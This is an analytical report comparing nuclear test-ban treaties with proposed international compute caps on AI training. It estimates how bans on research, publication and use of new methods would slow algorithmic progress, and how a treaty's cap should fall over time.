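The first treaty, which took effect in October 1963 according to the Nuclear Museum, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. It did little to restrict design, because underground tests could still be of any size. *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban* (von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine, 1987) points out that the treaty made some effects harder to study, such as the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion in near space.

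In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit each underground nuclear test to 150 kilotons. That is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The treaty did not take effect until December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association, but both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

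The United States has carried out no nuclear explosions since 1992, under a voluntary moratorium. A 1996 treaty would ban all nuclear explosions worldwide, but it has not taken effect because 44 named countries must ratify it first. Axios' *Why the U.S. stopped testing nuclear bombs* (2025) lists three that never signed (India, North Korea and Pakistan) and five that signed but didn't ratify, including the United States and China. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

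| Limit | Largest legal experiment | Nearest counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 treaty | Underground explosion of any size | A rule about where training runs take place |
| 1974 treaty | Underground explosion of 150 kilotons | A per-run cap |
| 1992 moratorium and 1996 treaty | Experiment without a self-sustaining chain reaction | A ban on all training runs |

### Progress below the 150-kiloton ceiling

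The 1974 ceiling resembles a per-run cap because it limited the size of each test but not the number of tests. The United States carried out about 20 tests a year between 1970 and 1985, according to von Hippel and colleagues.

It also let designers keep testing the most difficult part of a weapon at full power. A modern warhead has two stages. A small fission bomb, called the primary, ignites a larger secondary stage, which releases energy from fusion as well as fission. American primaries typically yield less than 15 kilotons, and nearly all the reliability problems that worried the laboratories involved primaries. Many American tests in the early 1980s were between 5 and 15 kilotons, with another cluster close to the ceiling.

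Designers couldn't legally test the largest complete weapons at full yield, but they still built them. The American MX missile's warhead entered service in 1986 with a yield of about 300 kilotons, twice the test limit. By 1987, the laboratories had put explosives that are much less likely to go off in an accident into the warheads of all American cruise missiles and into bombs in the megaton range. They were also studying exotic ideas such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. So the test limit didn't stop progress, although it might have slowed it.

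A much lower ceiling would have had a very different effect. Von Hippel and colleagues looked at a proposal to limit tests to 1 kiloton. At about that size, designers can start to use boosting, in which a little fusion fuel strengthens the explosion of the primary. A primary must yield about 10 kilotons to ignite a high-yield secondary efficiently. A strict 1-kiloton limit would therefore have kept designers from developing new types of weapon with yields above a few kilotons.

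They also considered allowing one extra test a year, at 5 to 15 kilotons, to check that old weapons still worked. Certifying even a modestly improved version of an existing warhead typically took about ten tests, so a laboratory that used all of these extra tests for design would have needed about a decade to certify one.

The effect of a size limit therefore depends on whether it is above or below the size at which the important processes begin. The two nuclear limits differ by a factor of 150. The limits for approved and new methods in MIRI's draft treaty differ by a factor of 100, so the lower one could block informative experiments that the higher one allows. Weapons designers knew roughly where their thresholds were, but AI researchers know this for only a few methods.

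Von Hippel and colleagues also warned that small legal tests would let physicists explore principles they could use in larger weapons if the treaty broke down. A per-run cap carries the same risk.

Ernest Graves, an American general who worked on the nuclear weapons programme, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers interview *Ernest Graves* that he and his colleagues got the negotiated ceiling on test yields raised to three times the original proposal. He also saw a need to speed up high-yield tests before the limit took effect. AI developers would have a similar reason to finish their largest training runs before a compute cap began, which would leave them with stronger models to use as teachers for smaller ones.

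### What replaced the explosions

Since 1993 the United States has relied on its stockpile stewardship programme to check its weapons without exploding them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). Physicists write computer programs that simulate a nuclear explosion, then compare the results with data from the country's 1,054 earlier tests. If a simulation matches those tests, they have more reason to trust its predictions for an ageing or slightly altered weapon.

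New experiments supply some of the missing data. In a subcritical experiment, conventional explosives compress plutonium or uranium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 lasers at a tiny capsule of fusion fuel to study conditions like those inside a weapon. In December 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, and the capsule released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy.

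Computers have improved even more. Designers created much of the current American stockpile on machines that performed about ten million operations per second, according to the National Academies' *Potential Impact of Foreign Testing*. El Capitan, a supercomputer built mainly for stewardship, reached about 1.7×10^18 operations per second in 2024, more than 100 billion times as many.

Stewardship has worked better than many people expected. In the 1980s, opponents of a test ban pointed out that more than a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had developed reliability problems, and that tests had helped find or fix three-quarters of those. But the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that the United States could maintain its weapons without tests better than an expert committee had expected ten years earlier. Frank Rose, a former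 deputy head of the agency that runs the weapons laboratories, told Axios that every president since the late 1990s had been able to assure Congress each year that the weapons remained safe and effective.

That is good evidence that simulation and small experiments can replace large ones for keeping a known design working, but inventing a better design is harder.

### What designers can certify without testing

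The National Research Council concluded that under a test ban, a country can confidently deploy only weapons within the range of designs it has already tested. Russia and China probably couldn't field new types of strategic weapon outside that range without several tests of more than a kiloton.

France began work on a new warhead with large experiments and finished it with simulation. Mian (2016) reports in *A step toward what?* that France's nuclear weapons establishment describes this warhead, made for air-launched missiles, as the first in the world whose safety and reliability were demonstrated by simulation. But France had prepared for the test ban by validating a "robust warhead" concept in its last test series, in 1995. It based the new warhead on that concept because it couldn't guarantee exact copies of the old one without tests.

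In an official review in 2013, Britain estimated that it would need 17 years to design, certify and produce a new warhead for ballistic missiles, even starting from a well-understood concept. A warhead for a cruise missile might take 24 years. Britain also thought that a faster programme might be possible at high risk. These planning estimates don't show how much of the time is due to the lack of testing.

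The United States nearly ran such an experiment with the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons laboratories, chose a design in 2007 and planned to certify it without a nuclear test. JASON, a group of scientific advisers to the government, reviewed the plan that year and found that certification was not yet assured. Congress withheld funding and the Obama administration cancelled the programme in 2009, so nobody found out whether the plan would have worked.

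The W93, a new warhead for submarine missiles, is now the more important case. NNSA expects to produce it from the mid-2030s and says it will need no explosive test because its nuclear parts will draw on previously tested designs. Some analysts still worry that new warhead designs could lead to demands for testing, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the W93 succeeds, it will show that designers can recombine and adapt proven ideas without explosive tests, but not that they can invent new ones.

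Countries with few tests can do much less. The United States has conducted more than 1,000 tests, the Soviet Union conducted 715 and France 215, while Britain and China stopped at 45 each. South Africa built six simple uranium weapons without testing any of them. The National Research Council thought other countries with enough nuclear material could do the same, but couldn't trust a modern two-stage weapon without tests of more than a kiloton. This fits the history of the hydrogen bomb, which took many tests to develop, as American scientists had warned in 1949 that it might.

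Mian is more sceptical that a test ban constrains anyone. He points out that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and even Pakistan, with only six declared tests, all expect to keep developing warheads. But much of his evidence is official statements and claims from weapons programmes, which have reason to sound confident. Pakistan may trust its newer warheads without anyone knowing how well they would work. The National Research Council's distinction between designs inside and outside the tested range explains most of his examples.

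Demand also fell around the time testing stopped. More than 115,000 people worked on American nuclear weapons at the end of the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, and funding dropped after the Cold War. The National Research Council says that even in the testing era, the United States left several advanced concepts undeveloped mainly because its armed forces had no requirement for them. Few radically new weapons have appeared since 1992 partly because governments haven't asked for them.

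### Would new tests help?

This question became a political issue again at the end of October 2025, when President Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he didn't expect explosive tests to resume, as McKenzie (2025) reports in *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE*. In December, the Congressional Research Service said it was still unclear what would change.

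The administration's public argument has been mostly about parity. In February 2026, Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said the United States would not remain at a disadvantage to China and Russia, and that data from June 2020 pointed to a small underground nuclear explosion in China. China denies it. *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026), a Slovenian report based on AFP, adds that an American think tank found no convincing evidence of an explosion and that the test-ban organisation had detected no event that looked like a nuclear test. By early October 2026, Washington had not clearly said whether it would resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

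Several experts think the United States would gain little technically from testing. Jill Hruby, a former head of NNSA, says very small nuclear tests would provide additional information but stewardship doesn't need them (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). The Hoover Institution notes that such tests could benefit China somewhat, because it has much less test data. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who similarly argue that if the United States resumed full-scale tests, other countries would do the same and use them to catch up.

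If they are right, another large experiment is most valuable to whoever has run the fewest. A compute cap would probably work the same way, because companies that had already trained very large models would keep the results and experience, and newcomers could no longer get either.

### Why a cap could slow research less than a test ban

The most important difference is that a small training run produces a complete, working model, which AI researchers can test directly. A subcritical experiment never becomes a nuclear explosion, so physicists have to calculate what would happen next. Small runs were enough to show that the transformer worked, but the hydrogen bomb required some of the largest experiments ever carried out.

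A compute cap also limits final models as well as experiments. The designers of the MX warhead had to extrapolate because they could test only up to 150 kilotons but had to deliver 300. Under a compute treaty, nobody may train a model above the cap, so developers would have to extrapolate only if new methods faced a lower limit than approved ones, as in MIRI's draft.

A compute cap would also leave room for far more experiments. American weapons designers conducted about 20 tests a year under the 150-kiloton ceiling, while OpenAI could fit thousands of runs a year under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

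AI developers also need less proof than weapons designers that a design works. A warhead may sit in storage for decades and must then work the first time, so even modest changes took about ten tests. A company can release a model, watch how people use it and correct it a month later.

Past large experiments are also more useful in AI than in weapons design. Physicists use old test data to check their simulations, while AI researchers can use existing large models to produce training data for smaller ones and to help with the research itself.

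Governments had a monopoly on weapons design and worked on it in a few secret laboratories. Efficiency research takes place in companies and universities around the world, and researchers can share the results unless a treaty restricts that too. It is also harder to detect than a nuclear test, because no network like the one that monitors nuclear tests could find every cluster of eight H100s. When complete, that international network should have a 90% chance of detecting an ordinary underground explosion of about 0.2 kilotons anywhere in the world. In September, the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to further improve detection of small tests (NNSA 2026).

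### Why a cap could slow research more

Test bans never limited computer simulation, the main substitute for nuclear testing. After weapons laboratories lost the ability to test explosions, they got vastly better computers, which made their simulations more detailed every year. AI researchers replace a large training run with a series of smaller ones and a scaling law, a curve that predicts how results change with size. The smaller runs need the same chips as the large one, so a hardware cap would take away both the large run and its substitute.

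Scaling laws are also a weaker substitute for full-scale tests than good weapons simulations are. Physicists have equations for how metal compresses and neutrons multiply, although they needed test data to make the simulations accurate. AI researchers have no comparable theory of why a method works. They can often predict a larger model's average error by fitting a curve to results from small runs, but predicting which new abilities the model will have is much harder.

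Weapons designers also had secure funding. The American government paid for new supercomputers, lasers and laboratories partly to make up for the loss of testing, and it wanted to keep experienced designers employed even when it had ordered no new weapons. AI companies have no such guarantee, so a treaty that stopped large training runs but provided no public money for research would threaten efficiency work more than a test ban threatened weapons design.

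Finally, stewardship had the modest goal of keeping old weapons working. For AI, the equivalent would be keeping an existing model running, which requires no progress in training. Nuclear weapons designers have shown that skilled people can preserve and adapt what they know without large experiments, but they have never had to improve by anything like a factor of three a year without them.

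## Estimate what restricting research and publication would add

Weapons designers kept working on theory and simulation under test bans. An AI treaty could go further by adding a research restriction, a legal limit on doing or publishing work that makes AI training more efficient. If most researchers obeyed it, adding this restriction could slow algorithmic progress much more than a compute cap alone. The most uncertain part of the estimate is how many would obey.

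Advocates of caps often want to restrict research and publication too because they don't expect a cap to be enough. Barnett found that a very low cap would still have allowed half of the innovations in his catalogue, and he concludes that caps probably need legal frameworks alongside them. Sanderson and colleagues argue that even if the world's compute stopped growing, researchers could keep improving models with methods that work at any scale. The better models might never cross the compute thresholds that trigger government rules.

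Scher and colleagues give three reasons for banning some research. First, if algorithms improve 3× a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor shrinks threefold every year, until ordinary home computers become dangerous. Second, progress can come in jumps, possibly without warning. The transformer's 7-fold gain equaled almost two years of normal progress, and another jump like that might happen. Third, an approach other than deep learning could need so little compute that no cap would contain it.

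### What the draft treaties restrict

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI methods that either reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI or makes AI more capable. None of the draft treaty's articles restricts such improvements. Instead, member states meet at least once a year to review a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP. The draft therefore relies on lowering the cap, however fast algorithms improve.

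Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty restricts research. It covers training methods for general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. It also covers methods for training across scattered sites and better AI chip designs and manufacturing methods. The treaty's technical body sorts this work into controlled research, which people may do under monitoring, and banned research. States must also stop anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

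The word "dramatically" leaves a large gap in the ban. A 10% saving isn't dramatic, but eleven such savings make training more than three times as efficient if they multiply in full. When Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to a small transformer one at a time, the best gave less than a twofold gain. Scher and colleagues' commentary goes further than their treaty text and says the ban must cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. Negotiators would have to put that requirement in the treaty itself to stop the small improvements that add up in most years.

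Each state would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and take reports of banned discoveries made by accident. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including rewards for whistleblowers and automated review of code, and says some are not ready to use.

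The draft's permitted-algorithms rule limits training runs above 10^22 FLOP to methods on an approved list. MIRI says the list would allow algorithms that existed before the agreement, and inspectors would treat anything newer as evidence of illegal research. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version of the treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such list in its article on training. Under that version, developers must submit their training code and may go ahead if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days.

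### Banning use, publication or research

Restricting research and restricting publication are separate measures. The two would have affected the transformer differently had either been in force when researchers at Google invented it in 2017.

A ban on use above 10^22 FLOP would have allowed all the experiments in the original transformer paper, which together used 1/250 of that compute. But nobody could have trained a large transformer until the technical body approved the design. That restriction would have removed most of the benefit, because the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

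If publication had been banned, Google could still have used the transformer, but everyone else would have had to discover it independently or hire someone who knew about it.

A ban on research would have made the experiments a crime. But they needed only one machine with eight chips, which inspectors would have had little chance of finding.

| Ban | How it slows progress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
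| Use in large runs | Discoveries don't improve legal models | Small runs escape inspection |
| Publication | Ideas spread slowly and laboratories repeat each other's work | Rivals often rediscover methods within months |
| Research | Fewer people and chips look for better methods | Small experiments are easy to hide |

### What a ban on use would do

If inspectors enforced the permitted-algorithms rule perfectly, methods would nearly stop improving in legal runs above 10^22 FLOP. Some progress would continue because the scientific literature from before the agreement contains many ideas that nobody has tried in a large model, and developers could find better settings and combinations for old methods. Data might also keep improving, since MIRI says only that the agreement would limit improvements in data quality "to some extent". Anson Ho suspects that data produced most of the recent gains,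 so better data could still allow substantial progress.

Nobody checks which methods a developer uses for runs below 10^22 FLOP. MIRI describes this as a gamble that illegal research won't make such small runs dangerous. A run of 10^22 FLOP needs a 100-fold efficiency gain to match what old methods achieve with 10^24 FLOP. That takes about four years if efficiency improves 3× a year, or almost 18 years if it improves 1.3× a year.

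The gap is more serious because someone could use a new post-training method to improve a large model trained before the treaty, with less than 10^22 FLOP. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on answers from DeepSeek's R1 took less than a tenth of that. Scher and colleagues worry about future methods that make much better use of fine-tuning, and the approved list would not stop anyone from applying them at this scale.

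The upper limit in MIRI's draft would therefore hardly have to fall if the rule worked, but the lower limit would have to fall as fast as people kept finding better methods, legally or not.

### What secrecy would do

AI developers rely heavily on one another's papers. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed only five. A ban on publication would cut off the future supply of such outside ideas, though it couldn't withdraw the papers that people have already read.

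The leading American companies already keep many of their methods secret, so current rates of progress already reflect some of the slowdown that secrecy causes. But in *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that frontier companies still publish research on training across scattered clusters, which the MIRI draft would restrict. A publication ban would probably change more for universities and for companies such as DeepSeek, which describe their methods in detail.

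Rivals often imitate secret methods quickly, as they did with o1 and AlphaFold 2. Suppose a publication ban delays every rival by seven months, about as long as an academic team needed to come close to AlphaFold 2. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, each rival's methods would be 3^(7/12) ≈ 1.9 times less efficient than without the ban. This loss occurs only once, because the rival then improves as fast as before while staying seven months behind.

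The delays add up if laboratories build on each other's discoveries. In a chain of five discoveries, each from a different laboratory, a seven-month delay at each of the four handovers makes the fifth discovery 28 months late.

A much larger effect is possible in principle. Mertens and colleagues attribute about half of the 50-fold fall in compute they measured to progress shared by all developers. If all the shared progress disappeared, the annual rate would drop from about 6× to 2.5×. That is too much to expect from a publication ban, because knowledge also spreads when people change jobs and when companies release models that others can study.

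Duplicated effort has a similar upper limit. Imagine ten equal laboratories that share everything and then stop sharing altogether. Each now has a tenth of the researchers and compute behind its progress. With the exponents estimated earlier, 0.4 for compute and 0.24 for staff, each advances at

0.1^0.64 ≈ 0.23

of the old speed, so an annual gain of 3× becomes 1.3×. Real laboratories have never shared everything, and they couldn't isolate themselves completely.

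Restricting publication also slows the most worrying violator less than it slows everyone else. In Gan's model of an agreement to pause AI, a country that is behind advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as it catches up. A secret project already at the frontier has little left to copy, so a publication ban hardly slows it.

Scher and colleagues offer several American precedents for secrecy. Since 1946, information about nuclear weapons design has been secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. A 1951 law lets the government order inventors not to publish or use inventions that affect national security, and officials have issued hundreds of these orders on cryptography patents. Arms export rules also restricted cryptography until 1996. These cases show that a government can impose secrecy on private researchers,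 but they are poor evidence about how secrecy affects the rate of invention. Strong encryption is now an ordinary feature of phones and web browsers despite the earlier restrictions.

A publication ban would also make the cap harder to set, because estimates of algorithmic progress come from published models and papers. If research stayed legal but secret, negotiators would have to lower the cap knowing much less about how fast methods were improving. For this reason, and because rediscovery seems quick, I would count on no more than a one-time twofold benefit from banning publication alone.

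### What a research ban would do

Scher expects a credible ban to cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. He argues that most people obey the law and that investors would avoid an illegal and stigmatised field. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. MIRI advocates such a ban, which is another reason to treat the estimate with caution.

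We can use the ideas-production equation to estimate the effect of a cut this size. We start from the earlier case in which compute and staff both stay constant, which gives 13-fold progress in five years. The table assumes that the ban removes the same share of researchers and of experiment compute on its first day, and that neither grows afterwards.

| Researchers and compute that remain | Annual factor at the start | Progress over five years |
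|---|---|---|
| All | 3× | 13× |
| 50% | 2× | 7× |
| 10% | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| 1% | 1.06× | 1.3× |

If Scher is right, a research ban would nearly stop algorithmic progress. Even a ban that half the field ignored would cut five years of progress from 13-fold to 7-fold.

These numbers come from applying the equation to far larger changes than those used to estimate its exponents. If a few isolated researchers can't do useful work at all, progress would be slower than the table suggests. But a ban wouldn't affect everyone equally. A government with a secret programme could keep its best researchers and plenty of chips, and the cap has to hold against that programme, not the average researcher. Progress would also speed up again if secret projects grew every year.

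A cap alone may already drive some investors away, so the estimated effect of making research illegal should include only the additional loss of investment.

AI systems that can do research are a bigger complication, because a law can persuade people to change jobs but doesn't reduce the number of these systems that someone can run on the remaining chips. Scher points out that they are easy to copy and that small ones, which run on consumer hardware, are much harder to find than human experts. But monitoring AI systems intrusively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people that way. The bottom rows of the table are plausible only if the treaty starts before AI can do most of the research, or if inspectors can see what people use existing models for.

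For planning, I would assume a well-enforced ban leaves 10% to 50% of research effort in place. Progress would then average 1.2× to 1.5× a year over five years, compared with about 1.7× without a ban if compute and staff stayed constant. The ban would make a larger difference under a pure per-run cap, which takes no chips away from researchers.

### Useful research and safety research

A broad definition of algorithmic improvement covers a lot of work that nobody wants to stop. Under Miotti's definition, almost any successful machine learning research counts, because it makes some AI system more capable. MIRI's wording is narrower, but it could still cover methods that make existing models cheaper to run, because those methods can also make training cheaper.

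Safety research has the same problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models less likely to give harmful answers and also more useful. Barnett lists it among the sources of algorithmic progress after pre-training. A strict ban could block the next technique of this kind. That would be self-defeating, since Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only after safety researchers have built up years of success.

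They would let the technical body allow borderline work under monitoring, and would make exceptions for training runs such as safety evaluations. This would help, but officials would have to guess what a project will discover before it starts. Gan's model gives a reason to grant permission generously. In one illustrative example, cooperation between rival powers is sustainable for about 19 months, and safety research that both sides carry out and verify extends this to more than 25 months.

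### Can anyone detect small experiments?

Inspectors cannot reliably find clusters as small as eight H100s, so a determined researcher could do a lot of useful work illegally with little risk of being caught.

Scher has two replies. First, people who work at AI companies report that many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail in larger ones, so a violator who wants to be sure an idea works needs a bigger and more visible cluster. Second, few people can advance the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and the head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model. Intelligence agencies might well notice if several of these people disappeared into a secret project.

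Both replies work better against a large programme than against a small one. Someone who invents a method on eight chips can leave it untested until the treaty collapses, or pass it to a government that has hidden chips. Scher and colleagues admit that an approach other than deep learning might need only a few people and ordinary computers. The ban would probably slow the routine improvement of large models more reliably than it would prevent an unexpected advance.

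### Academic freedom

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and defend the ones they propose only as necessary. Their proposed ban on teaching and publishing would affect many people outside the frontier companies. They estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, 14 times their figure for technical staff at the leading companies. Most academic projects use a handful of chips, and many have little to do with general-purpose AI, but the researchers might still have to ask whether the rules apply to them.

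It's also unclear whether such a ban would survive in American courts. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether automatic secrecy violates the right to free speech.

Voluntary limits are less of a burden. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Other scientists who accept a danger may also restrain themselves, but AI researchers would have to give up the main aim of their field, while the biologists gave up only a few types of experiment.

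### Moving to countries outside the treaty

Researchers could emigrate to a country that hasn't joined the agreement. Barnett warns that regular interviews with researchers won't work if they move to states that refuse to cooperate.

MIRI's draft is meant to make such a move pointless. Members wouldn't sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and they would have to stop their own citizens from helping with banned research abroad. An emigrant might still discover a method on a few chips, but would struggle to find enough hardware to train a large model with it. These restrictions work well as long as large models need large clusters, but they become less effective as training gets more efficient.

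Paying researchers could keep many of them from moving abroad. In the 1990s, an international centre gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they wouldn't sell their skills to other countries. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each to work on something else would cost $5 billion a year, about a sixteenth of what OpenAI is spending this year.

### Why a ban gets harder with time

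*The Closing Window* lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how reversible each is. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a better method. He rates a failure of research restrictions as difficult to reverse, but not hopeless. Governments can tighten a law that isn't working, although any progress made in the meantime would remain.

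Continued algorithmic progress also makes every other part of the treaty harder to enforce. MIRI's draft lets people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. A cluster that size performs about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year at 40% of peak speed. If algorithms become 500 times more efficient, it could produce a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP. That gain takes less than six years at 3× a year and less than three at 10×. A government that waits two years before acting has used a third of that time at the slower rate and most of it at the faster one.

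Barnett says that governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic for a cap with a wide margin. If the cap were 100 times lower than the largest existing runs, legal runs would take about four years to match them if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, or two years at 10×. But a cap that only just excludes a dangerous capability could fail within months.

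Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends acting early. But the steps he recommends for today are to track chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring technology, watch AI capabilities and pursue diplomacy. None of these would slow algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Summary* sketches a path to a treaty in which the United States and China also begin by sharing information and testing inspections, and limit research only in a later agreement. Negotiators who follow that path should expect algorithms to keep improving at roughly the current rate until that later agreement takes effect, and should set the first cap low enough to allow for that improvement.

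## Convert the estimated slowdown into a schedule for the cap

To turn an estimate of algorithmic progress into a schedule, negotiators divide the starting cap by the total improvement in algorithms since the treaty began. If A is algorithmic efficiency, the cap after t years is

C(t) = C(0) × A(0) / A(t).

This works even when the rate of efficiency improvement changes, so negotiators can use it with any estimate of how the treaty affects research. When efficiency improves by the same factor every year, it reduces to the formula C₀ / g^t from the start of the report.

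### Four cases

Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP and efficiency is improving 3× a year on the first day. The table uses the exponents from the freeze calculation, 0.4 for both λ (how strongly research responds to experiment compute) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find), and assumes staff numbers stay constant.

| Experiment compute | Kind of treaty | Progress over five years | Cap after five years | Annual factor at the end |
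|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research doesn't slow | Per-run cap that leaves chips alone | 243× | 4×10^21 | 3× |
| Frozen | No actor may add chips | 18× | 5.5×10^22 | 1.4× |
| Cut tenfold, then frozen | Hardware cap far below current holdings | 4.8× | 2×10^23 | 1.3× |
| Falls in step with the cap | Chip limit shrinks by the same percentage as the per-run cap | 8× | 1.2×10^23 | 1.2× |

The final caps differ by a factor of 50, although all four treaties start with the same headline number.

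In the bottom row, the schedule affects the research it is meant to offset. Better algorithms force the cap down, and a lower cap leaves researchers with less compute to find the next improvement. In the ideas-production equation, efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β, where E is experiment compute. If E falls in proportion to the cap, it is proportional to 1/A, which gives

g_A ∝ 1 / A^(β+λ).

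This has the same form as the equation for a freeze, with β + λ in place of β. The solution is therefore

A(t)/A(0) = [1 + (β + λ) × g₀ × t]^(1/(β+λ)).

With both exponents at 0.4 and g₀ at 1.10, efficiency grows by a factor of (1 + 0.8 × 1.10 × 5)^1.25 ≈ 8.2 in five years. Each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by a factor of 1.3 because ideas get harder to find, and by another factor of 1.3 because experiment compute halves.

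Because of this feedback, a fixed schedule would lower the cap further than necessary. Suppose the treaty lowers both limits threefold a year whatever happens to research. Under the same equation, efficiency improves only 4.9-fold in five years, because researchers lose chips so quickly. After those five years, the cap is 4×10^21 FLOP, although 2×10^23 would have been low enough.

A falling cap also affects how many chips people may keep outside monitored facilities. MIRI's draft allows 16 H100s outside them, which need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 40 days to reach the cap in the second row and three days to reach the one in the first. To keep the two-year delay even for the second row, the treaty would have to lower the cluster limit to less than one H100. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible lower limit, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already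 be quite difficult to find.

### The starting rate or the response?

Negotiators don't know how fast algorithms are improving now or how much a treaty would slow that improvement. The next table compares the two uncertainties by repeating the first two cases with a starting rate of 10× a year.

| | Starting rate 3× | Starting rate 10× |
|---|---|---|
| Research doesn't slow | 243×, cap 4×10^21 | 100,000×, cap 10^19 |
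| Experiment compute frozen | 18×, cap 5.5×10^22 | 440×, cap 2×10^21 |

The starting rate matters somewhat more than the slowdown. If the rate is 10×, the cap has to fall further even with a successful freeze than it would at 3× with no slowdown. At 3×, freezing compute makes the final cap 13 times as high. If the cap is set for 3× but the true rate is 10×, it ends up 24 times too high with a freeze and about 400 times too high without one.

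That result depends on adjusting β. The calculation assumes that experiment compute tripled every year before the treaty. If the same compute growth produced 10× progress, the difficulty of finding new ideas must have risen more slowly, so β is about 0.19. Keeping β at 0.4 would give 74× after a freeze instead of 440×, and the response to the cap would matter more. But β would be 0.4 only if experiment compute had grown 10× a year, well above the roughly 4× that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's total computing power.

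Existing data don't settle the starting rate. Whitfill and colleagues derive about 3.5× a year from the growth of time horizons, which takes post-training into account, but their 95% interval runs from 1.9× to 37×. Researchers can work on this estimate before a treaty starts, but they can't observe how progress responds to a cap until one is in place.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts progress from the first day of the treaty, when developers will already have methods that no released model uses. Whitfill and colleagues note a delay between discovering a method and deploying a model that uses it, if only because training takes time. Suppose laboratories hold a year's worth of such methods, equal to a factor of 3 in algorithmic efficiency. If negotiators estimated A(0) from released models, the cap would be three times too high from the start. With a freeze, the cap should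 fall to about 1.8×10^22 in five years instead of 5.5×10^22. Methods in academic papers that nobody has tried at scale add to this reserve.

The starting cap also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 based on what models could do with the algorithms of mid-2025. They left a margin for later progress but don't say how large it is. If a treaty took effect in mid-2027 and algorithms had improved 3× a year, the cap would have to start at 1.1×10^23 to exclude the same capabilities. If they had improved 10× a year, it would have to start at 10^22, which is the draft's threshold for inspections.

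Sudden discoveries are another problem, because the formula describes smooth progress. A jump as large as the transformer's would immediately make a correct cap about seven times too high. Negotiators can prepare for one such jump by starting the cap seven times lower, at about 1.4×10^23 FLOP, but until a jump came, the lower cap would forbid many harmless training runs.

Staff growth matters less. With β recalculated to allow for past hiring, progress over the five years after a freeze is 13× if staff numbers stay constant and 24× if they double every year, so the final cap is 8×10^22 in the first case and 4×10^22 in the second. Help from AI systems could matter more. If it lowers β as much as Anthropic's own productivity estimate implies, progress reaches 47× and the cap has to fall to about 2×10^22.

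The table also assumes that everyone is under the same limits. If a country outside the agreement kept improving its algorithms 3× a year while members froze their compute, its methods would be 13 times as efficient as theirs after five years. Publication, espionage or a returning researcher could bring those methods into member states, where people could use them in legal runs. A in the formula should therefore be the efficiency of the best methods anyone could obtain.

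Gan shows why late corrections are risky when there is a rival. In an illustrative example, two countries' computing power doubles every six months even while they pause AI development. A country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheats on the first day. If it waits two years to cheat, it needs only 5.7 months. By then, a treaty body that takes a year to agree on a correction might be too slow.

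### Measuring progress under the cap

Negotiators can correct for some of these omissions by measuring progress directly. Ho and colleagues checked their benchmark-based estimate this way. Among models of similar capability, they looked for later ones that used less compute. They also compared the capabilities of models trained with similar amounts of compute at different dates. But they had to rely on the models developers had released.

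A treaty's technical body could run the comparison as an experiment. At the start, it would train a reference model with compute equal to the cap and record its scores on a set of secret tests. Every six months, its staff would try to match those scores with as little compute as possible, using the best methods they knew. They should be free to use post-training and distillation from existing models, because developers would use both. If m(t) is the least compute that works, then

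C(t) = C(0) × m(t) / m(0).

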